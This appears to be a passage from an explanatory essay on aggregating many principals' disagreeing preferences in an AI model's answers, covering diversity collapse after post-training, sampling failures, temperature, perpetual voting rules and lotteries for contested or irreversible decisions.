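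Training also narrowed the answers of larger models in experiments. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side of each of six such disagreements. When trained directly on one side's answers, the models soon gave that side's answer to nearly all new questions, including ones on topics absent from the training, even where a model had at first leaned the other way.

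Drawing a principal for each query and instructing the model to answer as she would want may not solve this problem, because the training also weakened the models' ability to follow such instructions. When Dierking and colleagues told the models to answer from the other side, the models they had trained more complied less often. In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer expressed the requested view. A principal from the minority could therefore be drawn and still not get the answer she wants.

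The damage was reversible. Llama-3.1's scores for following and identifying the other side's view had both fallen to nearly zero. A little extra training on identification alone raised both above 90%, and the model mostly kept its usual answers when it had no instructions. The experiments used deliberately one-sided training, whereas companies train their models on many goals at once. The results therefore show what such training can do, not how much it has affected any commercial model.

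Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar narrowing in models that researchers use to imitate survey respondents. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they report that a model trained to follow instructions collapses to a single answer instead of varying its answers as a population would. These models did worse than their pretrained versions in every model family where a comparison was possible, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training.

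### Asking a model to toss the coin

A developer could instead state the odds in the prompt and ask the model to follow them. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Sample What You Say* with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They described a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. In five of the six distribution families tested, the model could correctly state the family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets. Larger models without special training did no better at sampling.

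Other tests point the same way. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models had to generate people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but every model's heights varied by only about 1 to 6 cm. Gu, De and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) that even powerful models couldn't sample reliably from a given distribution on their own, though they could when the researchers supplied a random number for them to convert.

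This suggests a simple design for per-query randomization. An ordinary program draws a number from 1 to 100, looks up the corresponding principal and gives the language model the policy to follow. The model then only has to carry out that policy, not choose one at random.

When nobody has collected ballots, the model might also estimate the odds for the lottery. Jang and colleagues found that asking models for the whole distribution of survey answers in one response produced less than half the error of asking them to play one respondent after another. But this may not work with small models. When Arabi and colleagues had the Qwen model list possible outcomes with their probabilities, those probabilities were as inaccurate as the model's draws.

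Training can fix much of the problem. Arabi and colleagues had the model produce many answers to the same prompt, then rewarded answers that had come up too rarely and penalized ones that had come up too often. The probability of heads for their coin fell to 4.1%, still eight times too high. The training removed 80% to 92% of the error on draws of colored balls from an urn and on survey questions where the prompt stated how people in a country had answered. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 2 points.

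### What temperature can and cannot do

Developers can also adjust randomness with a setting called *temperature*. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A low temperature favors the most likely words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

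If a single word decided between a plain answer and a refusal, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 would change them to 94% and 6%, the same as doubling β. At a temperature of zero, the model would never refuse. A developer could thus train a perfectly proportional mixture and then eliminate it by changing one setting, perhaps just to make the product more predictable. The result wouldn't be a one-shot lottery either, because the minority would never have had a chance of winning.

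Raising the temperature is a poor way to undo collapse. Suppose training has turned an 80% majority into 99.9% of the answers. A temperature of 5 would restore the original proportions, but it would also flatten the probabilities for every other choice of words. If the model had given 99.9% probability to the correct dose of a drug and the rest to one wrong dose, it would now write the wrong dose a fifth of the time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that temperature can't recover the diversity lost in training. Even when Arabi and colleagues used the correct distribution to pick the best temperature for each target, they removed only 19% of the error.

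A model's answers can also vary in wording without varying in the views they express. At an ordinary sampling temperature, a model might phrase its refusal in many ways and never explain how to fast. Anyone checking whether a model gives each view its share has to classify the answers by the view they express.

### Variation by context or by chance

Developers have another reason to let answers vary, unrelated to lotteries. Dierking and colleagues want a model to adapt once it knows what suits the user, for example by suggesting a recipe without animal products to a vegan. They see following a published rulebook, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, as similar, because it partly involves identifying which rule applies. Under this approach, two users get different answers because their situations differ, and chance would matter only for disagreements that context doesn't settle.

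For those cases, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each view should appear and penalize the model for departing from those proportions. They proved that the ideal result changes only how often each view appears, while the relative frequencies of responses within each view stay the same. The shares end up between those that ordinary training would produce and the target. If ordinary training would give 99% plain answers and 1% refusals, and the target is 80% and 20%, a medium-strength penalty gives about 95% and 5%. The developer would need a strong penalty to bring the minority view close to its target share.

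Their practical version, which they have tried in only two small experiments, measures proportions across all prompts on a topic, not for each prompt. They consider this the more natural goal, since it doesn't require the model to change its view when someone repeats a question. A model could meet such a target without randomness by always refusing some questions about fasting and always answering others. Each side would get its share of the responses on the topic, but a user who repeated a question would get the same response.

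## What are the options between one permanent draw and a draw for every query?

A developer can draw once per conversation, user, topic or fixed term. It can also choose without chance, based on a count of whose views have already governed answers. Answers that affect only the person asking don't need a lottery, and irreversible decisions usually call for a negotiated compromise instead.

### How much one draw should decide

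The 20 principals who want refusals can expect 20% of the answers whatever the unit of randomization, but the unit determines how much their actual share may differ from that. If *m* draws each decide an equal part of the AI's behavior, the standard deviation of their share is 0.4/√*m*. Suppose the 100 principals split 45, 35 and 20 on each of 20 contested topics. Over ten years, 50 users ask 1,000 questions about these topics in 200 conversations, spread evenly.

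A single answer is about the smallest unit that can sensibly have its own draw. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Dominik Peters (2024) considers a group of language models that represent different views and write a text together by voting. If they vote on every word or word fragment, a model with little weight can hardly finish a coherent passage, because the others can overrule it mid-sentence. A model told to use many emojis may stop proposing them after losing a few hundred votes, because an emoji would no longer fit the text. Drawing a new model for every word would cause the same problems.

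A draw per conversation or task keeps the AI from mixing steps of incompatible plans, as happened with the forum software. It does little about repeated asking, since a user can open a new conversation. Conversations also don't always match tasks, since someone who builds a forum over a week may start a new conversation every morning. The draw should therefore stay with the project.

If the developer draws once for each user and stores the result, asking again won't change it unless she opens another account or has a friend ask. With millions of users, the overall shares would be almost exactly proportional, provided that no user makes a large fraction of the queries. But each user still faces a one-shot lottery. One in five would get refusals on all 20 topics, much as if the developer had assigned refusals by birth year. A new draw every year would at least give those users another chance.

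A draw per topic gives everyone the same kind of answer to the same question, so opening a new account won't get a user a different one either. She would have to disguise her question as belonging to another topic. More traffic doesn't reduce the variation, because it doesn't create more topics. There is a 1% chance that refusals win none of the 20 topics. The AI might also explain fasting because adults may risk their health, and then refuse to discuss climbing without ropes. The developer should publish the list of topics before the draw, since anyone who could redraw the boundaries afterwards could move important questions into topics their preferred side had won.

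A draw for a fixed term, such as a year or one generation of the model, resembles Amar's regular elections. The AI is consistent throughout the term, and a harmful result lasts only until the next draw, when newcomers can take part. Over ten annual draws, though, there is an 11% chance that refusals never win. People who rely on the AI would also have to adapt whenever the winner changed. And a side that wins one term can do things whose effects outlast that term, such as releasing the confidential document or, if the AI helps train its successor, passing on that side's views.

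| One draw per | Standard deviation of the 20% share | Effect of asking again | Where the AI is consistent | How long a bad draw lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.3 points | New draw | Within an answer | One answer |
| Conversation | 2.8 points | New draw in a new conversation | Within a conversation | One conversation |
| User | 5.7 points | None without a new account | For each user | Until that user's next draw |
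| Topic | 8.9 points | None unless the topic seems different | Within a topic, for everyone | Until that topic's next draw |
| One-year term | 12.6 points | None until the next term | Everywhere, for a year | Up to a year |
| Lifetime of the model | 40 points | None | Everywhere | Permanently |

Developers can also combine units by storing one draw for each pair of user and topic. The standard deviation here is again 1.3 points, because there are 1,000 pairs. A user can't get a new draw by repeating her question, and she is very unlikely to lose on every topic. Two users may still get different answers to the same question, and a secret would still get out through any user whose draw favored release.

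### Proportional shares without chance

A group that makes many decisions can give each side its share without a lottery by keeping track of who has won. Martin Lackner introduced this approach in 2020 as *perpetual voting*. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) illustrates it with a group of friends who make a decision every week, knowing what each of them wanted in earlier weeks but not what anyone will want later.

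*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) describes a simple rule called Perpetual PAV. Each voter marks the options she approves of, and her vote has a weight of 1/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the number of past decisions she approved of. The option with the highest total weight wins. If each of the 100 principals approves only of her favorite policy, the first ten decisions go as follows.

| Decision | Plain answer | Warning | Refusal | Winner |
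|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 | Plain answer |
| 2 | 22.5 | 35 | 20 | Warning |
| 3 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | Plain answer |
| 4 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | Refusal |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 | 10 | Warning |
| 6 | 15 | 11.7 | 10 | Plain answer |
| 7 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 10 | Warning |
| 8 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 10 | Plain answer |
| 9 | 9 | 8.8 | 10 | Refusal |
| 10 | 9 | 8.8 | 6.7 | Plain answer |

The three groups win five, three and two of the first ten decisions, which is as close to their proportional shares of 4.5, 3.5 and 2 as whole numbers allow. After 20 decisions, the split is exactly proportional, at nine, seven and four. Ten independent draws would have an 11% chance of producing no refusals.

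The rule can also select the compromise that random dictatorship misses. If both outer groups approve of warnings as well as their own favorites, all 100 principals approve of warnings, so warnings always win.

Easy questions, however, make the 20 wait longer. Suppose the AI first answers ten questions on which all 100 principals agree. Everyone then has a weight of 1/11, and one more win hardly changes it. The 20 now get their first refusal on the 24th contested question instead of the fourth. After 1,000 easy questions, they would wait through about 2,000 contested ones.

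Lackner and Maly show that this problem affects every proportional rule whose weights depend only on past wins. Another of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Consensus, avoids it and also limits how long anyone can go without a win, but it is harder to explain to voters. A developer could instead leave easy questions out of the count, but someone would have to decide which ones are easy.

### A guarantee for groups

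*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026) studies guarantees for groups of like-minded voters, who don't have to register as a group. If 20% of the voters have an option they all approve of in every decision, at least 20% of the outcomes must each be approved by at least one member of the group. If they have such an option in only half of the decisions, the guarantee falls to 10%.

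A method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for Swedish parliamentary elections meets this standard while making decisions one at a time. It treats each decision as a burden of 1, shared by the people who approve of it, and picks the option that keeps the largest total burden on any of them as low as possible. For the groups of 45, 35 and 20, it makes the same ten decisions as Perpetual PAV. Chandak and colleagues also study two methods with stronger guarantees for some groups, but one requires knowing the number of decisions in advance and the other requires all the votes.

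Easy questions also weaken this guarantee. If everyone agrees on 80% of the questions, the 20 already approve of far more than a fifth of the answers, so the guarantee is met even if they approve of none of the answers to the rest.

Chandak and colleagues tested these methods on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should injure when it can't avoid injuring someone. They trained a preference model for each of 197 countries and let these models vote. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 responses from each country. In one version of the test, the models made 100 decisions, each among 100 options on which countries tended to differ. Each country approved only its favorite option. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality between countries, where 0 means no inequality.

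| Method | Decisions the average country approved of | Decisions approved of by a country at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular option each time | 83% | 36% | 0.16 |
| Single model trained on all countries | 83% | 36% | 0.17 |
| Five rules that aim at proportionality | 64–76% | 37–40% | 0.15 |
| Countries take turns choosing | 48% | 21% | 0.18 |

The single model made the same choice as the popularity vote in 87% of decisions, so training on equal numbers of responses did not give each country's view a proportional share. Inequality was only slightly smaller under the five rules in this test, though Chandak and colleagues describe it as much smaller, and the average country lost 7 to 19 percentage points. On average, the most popular option was the favorite of 83% of the countries, so they agreed more than the choice of options suggests.

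Ballots from real elections in Shasta County, California, support proportional rules more strongly. The method that needs all the votes in advance raised approval at the 25th percentile from 25% to 34%, while average approval fell only from 60% to 58%.

Taking turns is the closest of these methods to per-query random dictatorship, and it did worst on every measure. A country that chooses alone may pick something few others want, even when another option would please most of them. Drawing a country at random for each decision would probably do about as badly.

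Dominik Peters suggests using proportional rules in training as well. If 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them, a majority vote on each prompt will always reject emojis. A rule that tracks each rater across prompts would recommend emojis on about 40% of them. The developer would need to record who gave each rating. Peters notes that the proportions might still get lost later in training.

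### What proportional rules give up

Under Perpetual PAV, a voter can gain by pretending to dislike something that will win anyway. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third principal all prefer a correctly spelled answer to a misspelled one. On the next question, Ann and Bob disagree, and the third principal accepts either side. If all three report honestly, Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1/2 on the next question, and they tie. If Ann instead claims to want the misspelled answer, the other two outvote her, but she keeps a weight of 1 and beats Bob, who has 1/2, on the next question.

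Such lies are hard to rule out. Chandak and colleagues conclude from earlier impossibility theorems that no rule meeting their standard of proportionality can be strategyproof. They add that the order of the questions can affect the results, so whoever controls the order has some influence. An AI's users have some of that control. A user who knows that the fourth and ninth requests will be refused can ask fifth, and one who repeats her question is certain to get a different kind of answer before long.

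A rota in which each of the 100 principals decides one answer in turn keeps people honest if they value each answer separately, because each person's report affects only their own turn. After every 100 answers, the shares are exactly 45, 35 and 20. The rota falls short of the standard because the shares may be far from proportional before everyone has had a turn, and it misses compromises, as random dictatorship does. Shuffling the ballots before each round would keep users from predicting most answers.

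### An urn with a memory

Repeated draws can also depend on one another. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labeled with an option. In every round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, and the option she prefers becomes the decision for that round. She then relabels the losing ball with the winning option and puts both back. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label, because otherwise all the balls would eventually have the same label permanently.

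Brandl and Brandt proved that with enough balls and rare enough random relabeling, the decisions get arbitrarily close to a maximal lottery over time. For the 100 principals, a maximal lottery always adds a warning. If the urn starts with 1,000 balls split equally among the three options, nine tenths of them will be labeled for a warning after roughly 11,000 answers.

If the urn never changed, refusals would keep the 13% share they get when a principal chooses between two random policies. But each result changes the urn, so repeated draws gradually lead the group to the compromise, though the 20 end up with almost no refusals.

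The process is easy to run because voters only compare two options at a time. They can also join, leave or change their minds, and the urn will adjust. But Brandl and Brandt claim only that honesty is best for a voter who cares about just the current round. A principal who cares about the AI's later answers may be able to influence them by choosing dishonestly. Before the urn settles, the AI may also give answers, such as the plain answer full of typos, that everyone considers worse than another option.

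### Answers that affect only the person asking

If an answer affects only the person who asked, the AI can follow her values without a lottery. Dominik Peters quotes a survey that lists tuning models to individuals as one possible remedy for the problem of reducing many people's feedback to a single score. If users were divided like the 100 principals in the earlier example and each got her favorite policy, the average value would be 1, compared with 0.935 for always giving a warning and about 0.59 for random dictatorship. Users would also have little reason to misreport their preferences, since doing so would only make their own answers worse.

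It is hard to decide which answers are private. The length of a reply or the ingredients in a recipe usually matter only to the user, but a fake product review affects its readers. Even the fasting question is not clearly private, because a parent might be asking on behalf of a child.

Refusals are especially hard to handle through personalization. Hardly anyone wants their own question refused, although someone recovering from an eating disorder might arrange for refusals in advance. The 20 principals who want refusals are therefore mostly concerned about what the AI tells other people. Full personalization would give that concern no weight, and the principals disagree about whether it deserves any. A developer could let users choose the tone and detail of their answers, and hold a draw only over what the AI will help with.

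### Decisions that suit neither method

Some decisions are too important to settle with a single draw, and repeated draws don't suit them either because the results are permanent. Aziz and colleagues recommend mixtures for frequent decisions with low stakes. For rare decisions with high stakes, they consider a single definite choice best and a random choice second best.

The confidential document, which 45 principals want to release and 55 want to keep secret, is one such case. A compromise might be to publish it with the names removed. Suppose each side values its own choice at 1 and the other side's at 0. A single draw then has an expected value of 0.45 for those who favor release and 0.55 for the others, so both sides have reason to accept any compromise that each values at more than 0.55.

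If the fallback when negotiations fail is a fresh draw for every request, release is almost certain, so the 45 would reject any compromise worth much less than 1, while the 55 would accept nearly anything. A single draw may therefore be a useful fallback, even if nobody wants to hold it, because it gives both sides a reason to negotiate. Börgers and Smith's mechanism requires everyone to consent to a compromise, so one holdout among the 100 could still force the draw. The developer might have each side send representatives instead, but then some principals would be bound by a deal they had rejected.

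The sides can also trade across issues. Chandak and colleagues compare this to coalition governments, whose parties agree on a program covering many questions. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible she finds it. The principals who want to release the document might give that up in return for more plain answers about fasting. But a side that makes an irreversible concession should get something equally permanent in return, because the other side could otherwise go back on the deal later.

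Compromise also has drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that voting rules rewarding broad acceptability favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An AI that compromised on everything might serve many people tolerably but few well. This is a better reason to randomize among ordinary answers than to choose the document by lottery.

Sometimes no compromise is good enough for both sides. The developer can then keep the document confidential until a larger majority, such as two thirds, wants to release it, because publication cannot be undone. This favors the 55, and it is cautious only if waiting does no permanent harm. If the document warned of a contaminated drug, for example, people could die during the delay.
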